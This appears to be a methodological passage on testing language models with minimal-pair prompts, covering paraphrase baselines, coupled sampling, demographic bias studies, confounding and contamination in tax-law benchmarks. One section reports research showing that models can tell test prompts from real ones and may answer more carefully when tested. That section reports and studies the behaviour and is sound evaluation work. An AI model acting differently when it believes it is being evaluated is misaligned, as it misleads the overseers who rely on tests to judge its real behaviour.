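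Large rewrites were much harder to match with paraphrases of similar size. Adding expressive language to the same message took 222 token changes, and the closest paraphrase that stayed within that number made 142. When a paraphrase makes fewer changes than the edit, the baseline is too low and the edit's effect looks larger than it should.

### Why reruns are too weak a control

Sampling noise can hide an edit's effect on the flip rate if the tester runs each prompt only once. Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability 0.6 to the first prompt and 0.7 to the second. One run of each will give different answers 46 percent of the time. But two runs of the first prompt will differ 48 percent of the time, so the edit seems to make the answers more consistent.

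With many runs, the tester can check whether the edit has any effect beyond this noise. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) uses a permutation test, which needs only the answers. The tester collects the same number of answers to each prompt and measures how much the two groups differ. Software then pools the answers and repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, measuring the difference each time. If few random splits produce a difference as large as the real one, sampling noise is an unlikely explanation.

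A rewording can also pass this test. Yang and colleagues ran a version of it on four kinds of edits to patients' messages, with three medical questions and two models, for 24 combinations. In 14 of them, the edit had an effect beyond sampling noise, but in 12 of those 14, no measure showed the edit having a larger effect than a paraphrase. They caution that the two tests use different statistics, so changing the baseline from sampling noise to paraphrases may not account for all 12 failures.

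Another approach is to remove the sampling noise instead of averaging over it. Software can choose each token by adding a random number to the logarithm of every candidate's probability and picking the candidate with the highest total:

next token = argmaxₜ (log p(t) + uₜ)

where p(t) is the probability of token t and uₜ is its random number, drawn from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. In coupled sampling, as *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes it, the software records these numbers, changes the prompt, and uses the same numbers again. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, coupled runs differ only 10 percent of the time, always because "no" became "yes." The variance of the difference falls from 0.45 to 0.09, so a fifth as many runs give the same precision.

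Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, used this method with Llama 3 8B. They had the model invent 114 people, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the description with the same random numbers. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. The original median incomes of the two groups were identical, so comparing medians would not have shown this.

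Most work on coupled sampling compares models, not prompts. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) needed up to 75 percent fewer samples to compare models when the models all used the same random numbers. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) points out that this reduction depends on the paired answers tending to agree. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) adds a method for determining which coupled answers a tester needs to score.

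The two prompts in a pair should share a random seed, the number that determines all the random draws, but each pair should have a different seed. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave every question in a run the same seed. A draw that favored the letter B on one multiple-choice question then favored it on others, so the model got groups of unrelated questions right or wrong together. A tester who treated those answers as independent would be too confident in the result.

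Coupled sampling also doesn't remove the effect of wording. When Chatzi and colleagues changed a sea captain's name from Lyra to Maeve and reused the same random numbers, the second half of the story changed. The tester still needs paraphrases to find out whether changing the target fact affects the answer more than an edit like this does.

### MedPerturb and DiscrimEval against paraphrases

Two well-known findings look different with a paraphrase baseline. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The MedPerturb Dataset* that language models react more than clinicians do to a patient's gender and writing style. They edited patients' messages by swapping or removing the gender, or by adding uncertain language such as "maybe" or colorful language such as "wow" and "really." Four models, including GPT-4 and two from the Llama 3 family, answered three questions about each message: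 whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed resources such as lab tests. The clinicians in the comparison were 36 medical students.

Their evidence was mutual information, which measures how well the answer before an edit predicts the answer after it. It was lower for the models than for the students, and they took this to mean that the models were less stable. But mutual information also depends on how evenly the answers are split. A model that always answers "yes" scores zero, even though it never changes its answer. One that answers "yes" 99 percent of the time can score at most 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for a model that does so half the time. The models nearly always advised against managing at home and in favor of more resources, while the students' advice on home care was more mixed, so the models' uneven split may explain some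 of the gap.

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 100 of the messages with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four kinds of edits, three questions, two models and five measures, including flip rate, Jensen-Shannon divergence and mutual information. About six of these would pass at the 5 percent level by chance alone. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests in a group. Each group had 12 tests, so a result needed a p-value below about 0.004 to count.

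Only 5 of the 120 tests passed, all of them for colorful language on the 8B model. Those five reflect two effects, one on the question about managing at home and one on the question about coming in, and each showed up on more than one measure. No test of swapping or removing the gender passed. To check that the method wasn't too strict, Yang and colleagues swapped the gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The 8B model's answer flipped in 87 percent of pairs and the 70B model's in 96 percent, and both results passed easily.

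In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude 2.0 to make 70 kinds of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa. Their test questions, known as DiscrimEval, varied the applicant's age, race and gender. The model favored women, non-binary people and people who weren't white over the baseline applicant, a 60-year-old white man, and it disfavored people over 60.

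Yang and colleagues saw similar patterns in Llama 3.1. On the 70B model, describing the applicant as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.0 on average, enough to raise a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent. But none of their 14 comparisons, each changing one characteristic of the 60-year-old white man, showed a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase of the same length.

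They say this does not contradict the original result, since they tested a different model. Their measures on DiscrimEval also don't test whether the answers shift consistently toward "yes," while the regression Tamkin and colleagues used does. A paraphrase can change an answer as much as the applicant's race does without changing it in the same direction across scenarios, as in the invented example where 13 answers flipped each way.

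Tamkin and colleagues also rewrote their scenarios in six other styles, including a list of pros and cons and a sloppy version with typos. The effects varied in size but generally kept the same direction, which makes wording a less likely explanation for them. Their result for Claude 2.0 is therefore better supported than MedPerturb's claim about gender.

Even so, paraphrases can also shift answers in a consistent direction, so a consistent direction doesn't prove that the target fact caused the change. Yang and colleagues found this when they tested whether GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, would deny patients pain treatment. They compared 28 pairs of demographic groups and made a matching set of paraphrases for each pair. All 28 sets of paraphrases significantly shifted the average probability of denial.

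### When the fact should change the answer

For most of these edits, the ideal change was zero. But changing a fact such as income should change the answer by a known amount. The measured change must then both exceed the paraphrase baseline and match the required amount. To check the match, the tester can divide the measured change by the required change. The result is 1 if the answer changes by exactly the right amount, 0 if it doesn't change, and negative if it changes in the wrong direction.

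In 2026, the tax on a taxable income of $60,000 should be $3,360 higher than the tax on $40,000. If a tester asks about both incomes using five different wordings, a model might give the correct $4,552 and $7,912 with four wordings, but $4,552 and $6,952 with the fifth. Changing the wording moves the answer by at most $960, while changing the income moves it by at least $2,400, so the model clearly responds to income. The average rise is $3,168, or 94 percent of the correct change, but this average doesn't show that the model was exactly right with four wordings and made a tax bracket error with the fifth.

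For a yes-or-no answer, the tester can count a switch in the required direction as +1, a switch in the wrong direction as −1, and no switch as 0. The average should be close to 1 on minimal pairs and close to 0 on control pairs. Both kinds of pairs are necessary because a model could do perfectly on the controls by never changing its answer. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes training models to give equally good answers whatever the person's demographic group, and guards against this problem by separately checking that they still adapt when the group is relevant.

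A standardized effect size can be large even when the answers barely change. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports an experiment in which models answered surveys as particular people, before and after a change to one detail such as the person's education. One common measure divides the average shift by how much the shifts vary from person to person, so it is huge if a model shifts everyone by nearly the same tiny amount. The paper therefore also compares the shifts with real differences between groups of people. For a tax question, the equivalent is to report the error in dollars.

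Numerical answers also have a practical advantage, because the tester can average them without access to the model's probabilities. Without that access, even ten runs of a yes-or-no question may be too few. A model with a 25 percent chance of answering "no" will still answer "yes" all ten times about 6 percent of the time.

The paraphrase baseline also works with repeated runs. A tester could write 19 paraphrases of similar length to the edit, run every version many times, and compare each one's share of "yes" answers with the original prompt's. If the edit is no different from a paraphrase, it has only a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest of the 20 shifts.

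### What a null result leaves open

When an edit changes the answers no more than a paraphrase does, the paraphrases may be part of the reason. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording of a medical case is certain to preserve its meaning, and a doctor might well distinguish "somewhat intense" pain from "fairly intense" pain. If a paraphrase changes the meaning, some answers should change, which makes the baseline too high and can hide real effects. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for editing prompts, warns that free paraphrasing can also improve a model's accuracy, perhaps because the new version is clearer.

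MedPerturb and DiscrimEval also used small samples, of 100 messages and 70 scenarios. Failing to find an effect with so few cases doesn't show that there is none. To show that any effect is negligible, a tester can use an equivalence test, which means choosing in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter and then showing that the true difference is very likely smaller.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports how eight models did on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under different prompts. No model's accuracy differed significantly between prompts. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, all nine comparisons also met the standard for equivalence, with differences of less than 2 percentage points. For the small models, none of the nine did, because the results were too variable to rule out a larger difference.

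A baseline measured on one model and task may not apply to another. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave the same moral verdict on both versions of at least 9 out of 10 paraphrased scenarios. With ten scenarios, the margin of error is about 20 points. One of the five, DeepSeek-V3.1, was consistent on all ten when it answered without reasoning first. In the stock-trade scenario from *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, however, morally irrelevant edits changed how often DeepSeek-V3.1 reached a given verdict by as much as 71 points.

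Paraphrases also can't control for other details the model infers from the target fact. If a prompt gives a higher income, the model may also assume a different occupation or a more expensive city, and its answer may change for that reason. A paraphrase leaves the income unchanged, so it won't trigger those assumptions.

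## What else changes when one fact in the prompt changes?

A prompt never describes a situation completely, so the model has to fill in the rest, and what it fills in can depend on the fact that the tester changed. Gui and Toubia (2025, first posted in 2023) measured this with grocery prices in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They wanted to know whether a language model could stand in for shoppers in market research.

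They chose 40 products, including Coca-Cola and Tylenol, and looked up each one's regular price at Walmart. They tested 11 prices per product, from zero to twice the regular price in steps of 20 percent. At each price, they told GPT-4o mini (the July 2024 version) that it was a customer in a grocery store and asked 50 times whether it would buy the product. For comparison, they put the same question to about 1,000 Americans, who saw one randomly chosen price for each product.

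The people bought less as the price rose. The model bought more as the price rose from zero and less only at higher prices, so its demand curve was an inverted U. The curve kept its shape when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero, so the shape is not fully explained by free groceries probably being rare in the model's training data.

They also gave the model the same scenario with a blank to fill in, such as the price it had paid last time, the price of a competing brand or the number of days until the product expired. The model's guesses for all three rose with the stated price. These guesses would be sensible in a real store, where brands' prices tend to move together and very cheap food may be about to expire. But measuring the effect of price alone requires everything else to stay the same. If the model assumes that a cheap yogurt is nearly out of date, its purchases may reflect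 freshness as well as price. This could explain why it bought less at low prices, but the guesses and the purchases came from separate prompts, so the experiment doesn't prove that one caused the other.

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguous prompt. If Y is the purchase and D is the price, the question could mean either of these:

P(Y | D = $5) or P(Y | do(D = $5))

The expression on the left is the probability that a customer buys when we observe a price of $5, along with whatever else usually accompanies that price. On the right, "do" means that someone has set the price to $5 without directly changing anything else. These probabilities can differ, and when they do, no model can get both right from the same prompt.

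### Adding details or revealing the experiment

Specifying more of the situation was only a partial remedy when Gui and Toubia tried it. They had the model invent 500 shoppers for each product, with details such as age, income and household, and then varied the price for each shopper. The demand curve improved but still didn't match the human one.

They then fixed the price of a competing soda at $8.26, the regular price of the Coca-Cola. The simulated shoppers now bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and refused it otherwise. Real shoppers don't behave like this, because many never check the competitor's price. Mentioning that price gave it more weight in the decision than it would have in a store.

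In another experiment, Gui and Toubia gave the model details about real people who had answered the same pricing questions. With 14 demographic details in the prompt, the model's purchase rates were off by 22 percentage points on average. Adding a score for how reluctant the person was to spend money cut the error to 10 points, but as they added further traits, such as risk aversion and numeracy, it rose back to 20 points. They suggest salience as the reason but did not test it separately. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) calls the overall problem "background-reconstruction confounding": the model infers unstated facts from the edit, and stating those facts can give them too much weight.

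The other remedy is to tell the model about the experiment. The prompt explained that the price was drawn at random from a given range and that the customer saw only one price and didn't know about the others. The error fell for every GPT model tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1 percent and more than 60 percent. GPT-4o mini's error fell from 53 points to 40, so its predictions were still poor. The new prompt also asked the model to predict a customer's behavior instead of playing the customer, so some of the gain may have come from that change.

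Revealing the design also helped after Gui and Toubia fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the human survey answers. The error on new kinds of products was 13 points with the design hidden in both training and testing, and 11 with it revealed in both. When they mixed irrelevant Amazon purchase records into the training data, the difference was much larger, 23 points against 12.

### What a higher income suggests

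Income can shift a model's assumptions just as a price can. The single person in the earlier example earned $60,000 in 2024 and owed $5,216 in federal income tax. With a salary of $100,000, the tax is $13,841, so the answer should rise by $8,625. But the model might assume that someone with the higher salary puts $5,000 into a pre-tax retirement plan. It would answer $12,741, a rise of only $7,525. The tester would record 87 percent of the required change and might suspect that the model had misapplied the tax brackets, even though it had applied them correctly.

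We can separate the two effects by writing u for the unspecified variable, p(u | x) for how often the model assumes u when the target fact is x, and y(x, u) for the answer it then gives. The measured effect of changing the fact from a to b is

Δ = Σᵤ p(u | a) [y(b, u) − y(a, u)] + Σᵤ [p(u | b) − p(u | a)] y(b, u)

The sum on the left is the effect of income with the model's assumptions held fixed, here $8,625. The sum on the right is the effect of the changed assumptions, here −$1,100.

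Whether this spoils the test depends on the question. If someone writes, "I earn $200,000. What should I think about before tax season?", a good adviser would guess that investments and itemized deductions are more likely to matter than for someone earning $30,000. The person wants advice that suits their probable situation, so making a reasonable guess is part of adapting well, especially if the model states the guess. But the same guess spoils the test if the predicted change in the answer assumes that only income differs.

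A tax prompt can avoid this problem by specifying dependents, retirement contributions and the choice of deduction, as well as the filing status and year. Salience is less of a concern here than in a grocery store, because tax law determines how much each fact counts, but it is more of a concern for open-ended advice.

### Names and labels that carry several attributes

Survey researchers encountered this problem with human subjects well before language models. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, told 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and asked whether they would support attacking it. Half read that the country was a democracy and half that it wasn't. The word "democracy" also changed what people believed about the country's region, wealth, religion, racial makeup and trade with the United States, and the two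 groups' beliefs differed significantly on all ten background features in the survey.

Two versions of a question are information equivalent if they differ only in what they lead people to believe about the target fact. In symbols, if Z is the version of the text that a person reads and B is the person's beliefs about the background, then

B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

Researchers can check for unintended changes with a placebo test, in which they ask people about background features that the edit should not affect. Gui and Toubia do the same with a model, using fill-in-the-blank prompts. In an income test, the tester could ask the model to guess the person's job, household and deductions under both incomes. Different guesses would suggest that the edit changed more than the income, although they wouldn't show that the model used those guesses in its answer.

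Dafoe and colleagues compared three remedies. Asking people to think about the situation in general terms made no difference. Specifying details, such as the country's alliances and trade, brought the two groups closer on those details and on closely related ones, but not on others.

The best remedy was a story in which chance determined the fact. Everyone read about a fragile democracy whose president had been shot. In one version he survived and the country stayed a democracy, while in the other he died and the army took over. The path of a bullet doesn't depend on a country's religion or wealth, so people had little reason to change their beliefs about either.

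A tester could do something similar with income. Both prompts could describe an employee on a $60,000 salary who entered a raffle at work for a $20,000 cash bonus, and differ only in whether the employee won. Winning implies nothing about the person's job or family. The prompt should state the odds, though. When Dafoe and colleagues used a lottery for subsidized childcare places, some differences in belief remained, perhaps because winners assumed that the company had offered more places. A raffle also tests only how the model treats a windfall, which may differ from how it treats a salary.

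No such story exists for race. In another of their experiments, a welfare applicant was named either Emily or Latoya. Adding an assessment of her quality as a worker made people's beliefs about her work history similar for both names, but not their beliefs about whether she had grown up poor. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) use names in *AgentFairBench* to test language models on hiring, lending and medical triage. They found that the models' impressions of social class closely followed race, so they describe any effect as a response to everything the name suggests.

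In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested how much measured bias depends on the cue used to signal a user's race. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The cue was a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label such as "User is a Black male." In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and topic, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about which race the model favored.

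The cues also differed in how clearly they conveyed race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer users' race, it identified Black users 99 percent of the time from the label, 9 to 36 percent of the time from names, and less than 2 percent of the time from earlier conversations. OLMo never inferred from African American dialect that a user was Black, yet the dialect changed OLMo's advice more than it changed the other models' advice. A tester who used only dialect could easily mistake an effect of wording for an effect of race.

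They recommend using several cues, checking beforehand what each one conveys, and reporting the result for each. If a user would plausibly state the target fact, such as sex in a medical question, it is simpler to state it directly.

### Facts that seem important because the prompt mentions them

People usually mention a fact because they think it matters. If someone writes, "I earn $45,000 a year. Where should I take my parents for dinner?", mentioning the salary suggests that money is a concern. Changing the figure to $150,000 will probably change the recommendation. But if the same person mentioned their salary in passing, in a long message about a new job, and asked about dinner at the end, the model might give the salary much less weight, as most people would.

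The test measures how the model responds to a salary that the user has singled out. The model may respond more strongly to that salary than it would in an ordinary conversation. The minimal pair alone can't show whether it does, because the salary is equally prominent in both prompts.

The tester can make the test more realistic by putting the fact among other details, as a real user would, and keeping it in the same place in both versions. Running the pair once with the fact at the start and once with it among other details shows how much its prominence affects the answers. A control pair can give the same prominence to a fact that should be irrelevant, such as the month the user was born. The irrelevant clauses in CORE-100 hardly affected the answers, so mentioning a fact doesn't always give it weight.

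### Traces of the old fact

Incomplete edits are harder to avoid in a long document. For example, a tester might change the number of children in a nurse's loan application from one to zero but overlook a mention of day-care bills in her cover letter.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of nine open models in which the wording of résumés still revealed people's demographic identity after the identifying details were removed.

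Testers can keep the facts in a structured record and generate both documents from it, so that every passage that depends on the number of children changes too. They can also check for missed passages by deleting the edited line and asking a person or a model to guess what it said. If the guess is that the nurse has a child, another passage still implies it.

The tester also has to decide which other details to change. If the new fact is that the person has no children, the tester has to remove day-care bills because they contradict it. A three-bedroom apartment can stay, since people without children rent those too, and changing it would add a second difference between the prompts. Keeping everything else fixed sometimes produces an implausible person, such as a supermarket cashier with a salary of $400,000. Dafoe and colleagues describe the same limit in surveys, where fixing more details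 in a scenario makes an implausible combination more likely. The tester can avoid this problem by changing the salary less or choosing a job with a wide range of pay.

### Prompts that look like tests

A short question with round numbers and a strict answer format doesn't look much like a message from a real user. If the model treats it as a test, it may answer more carefully than usual, and the result may not apply to ordinary use.

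When asked, models can often tell test transcripts from real ones. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

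These scores measure an ability, but they don't show that a model thinks about testing when nobody asks, or that it answers differently as a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) offers slightly more direct evidence, reporting that internal activity differs between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six models it covers. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cautions that such signals can reflect a prompt's format more than its purpose.

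Format matters for small models. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to explain why a prompt looked like a test. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90 percent of the reasons concerned formatting, such as multiple-choice options, or made-up details, such as fake website names. In the larger models, that share was about 60 percent, and more of the reasons concerned the question's purpose or its resemblance to a known test. They then had a language model reword 200 prompts that looked strongly like tests. On average, the rewording changed the verdict to "real use" 48 percent of the time.

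In minimal-pair tests, the fixed answer format that makes two answers easy to compare may also reveal to the model that it is being tested. Testers can instead let the model answer freely and extract the figure or recommendation afterward. They can also start from real users' messages and change one fact in each, or at least avoid round numbers, using a salary of $61,340 instead of $60,000. Revealing the experimental design helped Gui and Toubia, and it suits a tester who wants a prediction about shoppers. Here it would defeat the purpose, which is to learn what advice a user would get.

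Results from bare prompts can fail to carry over to realistic ones even if the model never suspects a test. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) compared simple hiring prompts with ones that named a real company and described its location and culture. According to Morla and colleagues' summary, instructions to avoid bias worked with the simple prompts but not with the realistic ones. The added details might have made the prompts look less like a test, but they also gave the model more to base its decision on, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these mattered.

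### Showing the model both versions at once

The tests so far give the model one prompt at a time. A tester could instead give it both versions together and ask how the answers should differ, but this makes the task easier because comparing the versions reveals which fact matters.

In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) compared how well models that can process speech choose replies when they hear two versions of a sentence and when they hear only one. They recorded 189 sentences, each spoken with two different emotions, and wrote a suitable reply to each recording. When Gemini 3 Pro heard both recordings of a sentence and matched them with the two replies, it was right 91 percent of the time. When it heard one recording and chose between the same two replies, it was right 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.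 Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 86 to 60 percent. Most of the other models scored close to chance on both tasks.

A preference for one kind of reply could explain part of the gap. A model that always prefers the more sympathetic reply gets one recording right and the other wrong. That preference no longer determines the answer if the model must match each recording with a different reply.

Side-by-side presentation can also affect control pairs. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), 18 models judged anonymized résumés with added details that were irrelevant to the job. The models came closer to ignoring those details when they compared two résumés directly than when they scored each one separately. The size of this difference is hard to interpret, though, because the two settings had different ideal results: an even split of wins for direct comparison and identical scores for separate scoring.

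Users normally describe only their own situation, so a test of ordinary advice should present each prompt in a new conversation, with memory of earlier chats turned off. Otherwise the model's answer to the $40,000 question may be in its context when it answers the $60,000 one. Presenting both incomes together is still useful for diagnosing a failure. If a model gets both taxes right that way but gives the same figure for both when the prompts are separate, it can do the calculation, and the tester should look for what keeps it from using the income in a single prompt.

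## Do models adapt their tax answers when a fact changes?

Most of the evidence on tax comes from SARA, the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment, a set of 376 short cases about fictional US taxpayers. In one, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017, her spouse Bob had no income, and the two file separately. The question is how much tax Alice has to pay, and the correct answer is $6,621.

In *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) built their dataset from nine sections of the US tax code. They simplified the law to refer to nothing outside those sections, so the correct answers are not what a real taxpayer would owe. Testers therefore usually put the simplified law in the prompt, and the model has to follow it even where the real law differs. For each subsection, Holzenberger and colleagues wrote one case where it applies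 and one where it doesn't, making 276 yes-or-no questions. In another 100 cases, the answer is an amount of tax.

SARA also includes a translation of the law and the cases into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and this program gets every answer right. This makes SARA a good starting point for minimal pairs, because a tester who changes a fact can rerun the program to get the new answer. The original cases aren't minimal pairs, since a case where a subsection applies can differ in several ways from the one where it doesn't.

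Language models struggled with SARA at first. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, tested the strongest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on 100 of the yes-or-no questions. Its best score was 71 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They left out the tax amounts because GPT-3 was so poor at arithmetic with large numbers. They also wrote simple laws with made-up words and asked whether a given subsection applied to a person. In one set of 9,000 questions, GPT-3 made 2,272 errors, and in 2,204 of them it answered that the subsection applied when it didn't. A model with this tendency can get one half of a minimal pair right without using the fact that was changed.

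*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) counted a tax amount as correct only if it matched to the dollar. GPT-5 got 76 of the 100 amounts right and GPT-4.1 got 48. The researchers ran each prompt twice, and GPT-5 gave two different amounts in 18 cases and GPT-4.1 in 45. With this much variation, it is hard to tell in a minimal-pair test whether an answer changed because the fact did.

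### New numbers, new rules and new wording

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues suspected that models did well on SARA partly because they had seen it in training. For *Reasoners or Translators?* (May 2026), they used GPT-5.2 to produce new versions of the test. One version changed the numbers in the cases by up to 30 percent, another changed numbers in the law, and another changed both. Whenever a number changed in the text, it also changed in the Prolog program, which then calculated the new correct answer.

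Each of the 12 models received the law, a case and a question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. Its yes-or-no results cover only the 100 questions that involve numbers, and tax amounts had to be exact to count as correct.

| Model | Yes/no, original | Yes/no, new case numbers | Yes/no, new rules | Yes/no, both new | Amount, original | Amount, both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
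| GPT-5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 73 | 80 | 74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 86 | 84 | 75 | 81 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 95 | 83 | 84 | 85 | 49 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 82 | 81 | 84 | 42 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 80 | 81 | 80 | 10 | 15 |

All 12 models tested date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The tested models that did best on the original yes-or-no questions lost the most accuracy, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o stayed near 80 percent throughout.

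Rewording had little effect. Kordjamshidi and colleagues paraphrased 172 yes-or-no cases that need no calculation, and GPT-5 scored 90 percent before and after. The other models' scores changed by −3 to +6 points. This is a useful control, but it doesn't provide a paraphrase baseline for the questions with new numbers, because those are different questions.

### Had the models seen the test before?

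Kordjamshidi and colleagues attribute much of the drop to contamination, meaning that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data. This is plausible because SARA has been online since 2020. Blair-Stanek and colleagues had tested GPT-3 for contamination by showing it 20 SARA cases and asking where the text came from. None of its answers named SARA, and the most common was the IRS website.

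The 2026 study used a multiple-choice quiz instead. Each question showed the model four versions of a SARA case and asked which one matched the original exactly, with "none of these" as a fifth option. At first, all four were imitations with a few words replaced by synonyms, which revealed whether the model tended to favor certain positions. The researchers then put the original text in a position that the model rarely chose. The contamination score is

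κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is how often the model picks the original and pₑ is how often it picks that position when the original isn't there. For example, a model that picks option D 10 percent of the time when D is an imitation, and 70 percent of the time when D is the original, has a κ of 0.60 / 0.90, or 67 percent.

The estimates ranged from 25 to 29 percent for GPT-4o, 31 to 37 for GPT-4.1, 67 to 73 for GPT-5.2, and 91 to 92 for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures measure how well a model recognizes the original wording, so 91 percent doesn't mean that the model trained on 91 percent of SARA. A model might also recognize an original because it sounds more natural than the imitations. In the sample question that Kordjamshidi and colleagues print, the imitations refer to "no additional taxpayer" where a lawyer would more likely write "no other taxpayer." The researchers told the model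 that wrote the imitations to avoid wording that stood out, but a strong model may still notice such differences without having seen the case.

The contamination estimates also predict the drops only roughly. GPT-5.1, with an estimate of 47 to 57 percent, lost 24 points on the yes-or-no questions when both the cases and the rules changed, while Claude Opus 4, with a higher estimate of 60 to 63 percent, lost 10. The study has no estimate for GPT-5.

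### Did the questions also become harder?

For the versions with new case numbers, Kordjamshidi and colleagues had to write new false statements, which they made by raising or lowering the correct amount by about 1 to 5 percent. Some of the original false statements were much further off, such as one that put a taxpayer's exemption at $0 when she was entitled to one. If the correct tax is $6,621, a model that has only worked out that the tax is between $6,000 and $7,000 can reject a claim of $15,000 but not one of $6,820. So a lower score on the new questions could mean that the model had been relying on memory, or that it now had to calculate more precisely.

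The version with only new rules doesn't use these near misses. It keeps the original statements and recalculates which ones are true. The average score across the 12 models still fell from 93 to 83 percent, the same drop as with new case numbers, which suggests that near misses aren't the whole explanation. But the changes to the law were deliberately small, so a statement that used to be true may now be false by only a few percent, which would make it a near miss too.

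The scores on yes-or-no questions with new rules are also surprisingly similar. All 12 models got between 80 and 85 percent, even though GPT-5 calculated the exact tax under the new rules in 77 percent of the amount cases and GPT-4o in only 20 percent. If arithmetic were the main difficulty, GPT-5 should have done much better than GPT-4o on the yes-or-no questions. One possible reason for the similar scores is that some of the new answers don't quite match the new text, so a correct calculation is marked wrong. Kordjamshidi and colleagues checked the new rules and some of the new cases by hand, but the averages aren't enough to rule this out.

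The tax amounts are a better test because they involve no false statements, and a model that recited an old figure would usually be wrong. The 12 models averaged 58 percent correct on the original cases, 53 percent when the numbers in the case changed, 56 percent when the rules changed and 50 percent when both changed. GPT-5 fell from 80 to 74 percent, but with only about 100 cases, that drop could be due to chance. Since it still got 74 percent of the new amounts exactly right, it must have calculated most of them from the new numbers.

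All of these figures are averages over cases, and adaptation is a property of pairs. If a model gets a share p₁ of the original questions right and a share p₂ of the edited ones, the share of pairs where it gets both right must satisfy

p₁ + p₂ − 1 ≤ p(both right) ≤ the smaller of p₁ and p₂

With new rules, GPT-5 scored 98 and 85 percent on the two versions of the yes-or-no questions, so it got both versions right in 83 to 85 percent of pairs. GPT-4.1 scored 80 and 81 percent, so it got both right in somewhere between 61 and 80 percent of pairs. GPT-5 must therefore have answered more pairs correctly, even though GPT-4.1's two scores are closer together.

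Even that comparison mixes minimal pairs, where the change in the law makes a true statement false or a false one true, with control pairs, where the statement stays true or stays false. Scoring the two groups separately would show how much of GPT-5's drop comes from failing to adapt.

### Leaving the calculation to a program

Kordjamshidi and colleagues also tried having the model translate the facts of the case into Prolog. The program then applied the human-written rules and calculated the answer.

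This made the results steadier. GPT-5 got 95 percent of the numerical yes-or-no questions right in all four versions. On tax amounts, it scored 83 percent on the original cases and 89 percent on every changed version. GPT-4o gained the most, going from 10 to 82 percent on amounts in the original cases. The 12 models averaged 83 percent on amounts in the original cases and 80 percent when both the cases and the rules had changed. Some models were less steady. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, fell from 85 to 70 percent. On the yes-or-no cases without numbers, translating was worse than answering directly, with GPT-5 scoring 81 percent instead of 90.

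The adaptation in these results comes from the program, which has to use whatever income it receives. The results do show that the models usually find the new number and correctly record whose income it is and for which year. GPT-4o's errors when it answered directly therefore came mostly from misapplying the rules rather than misreading the facts.

The comparison favors the program in one respect, because the same Prolog rules also determine which answers count as correct. If an edit made the text and the program differ slightly, a model working from the text could lose points that the program would not.

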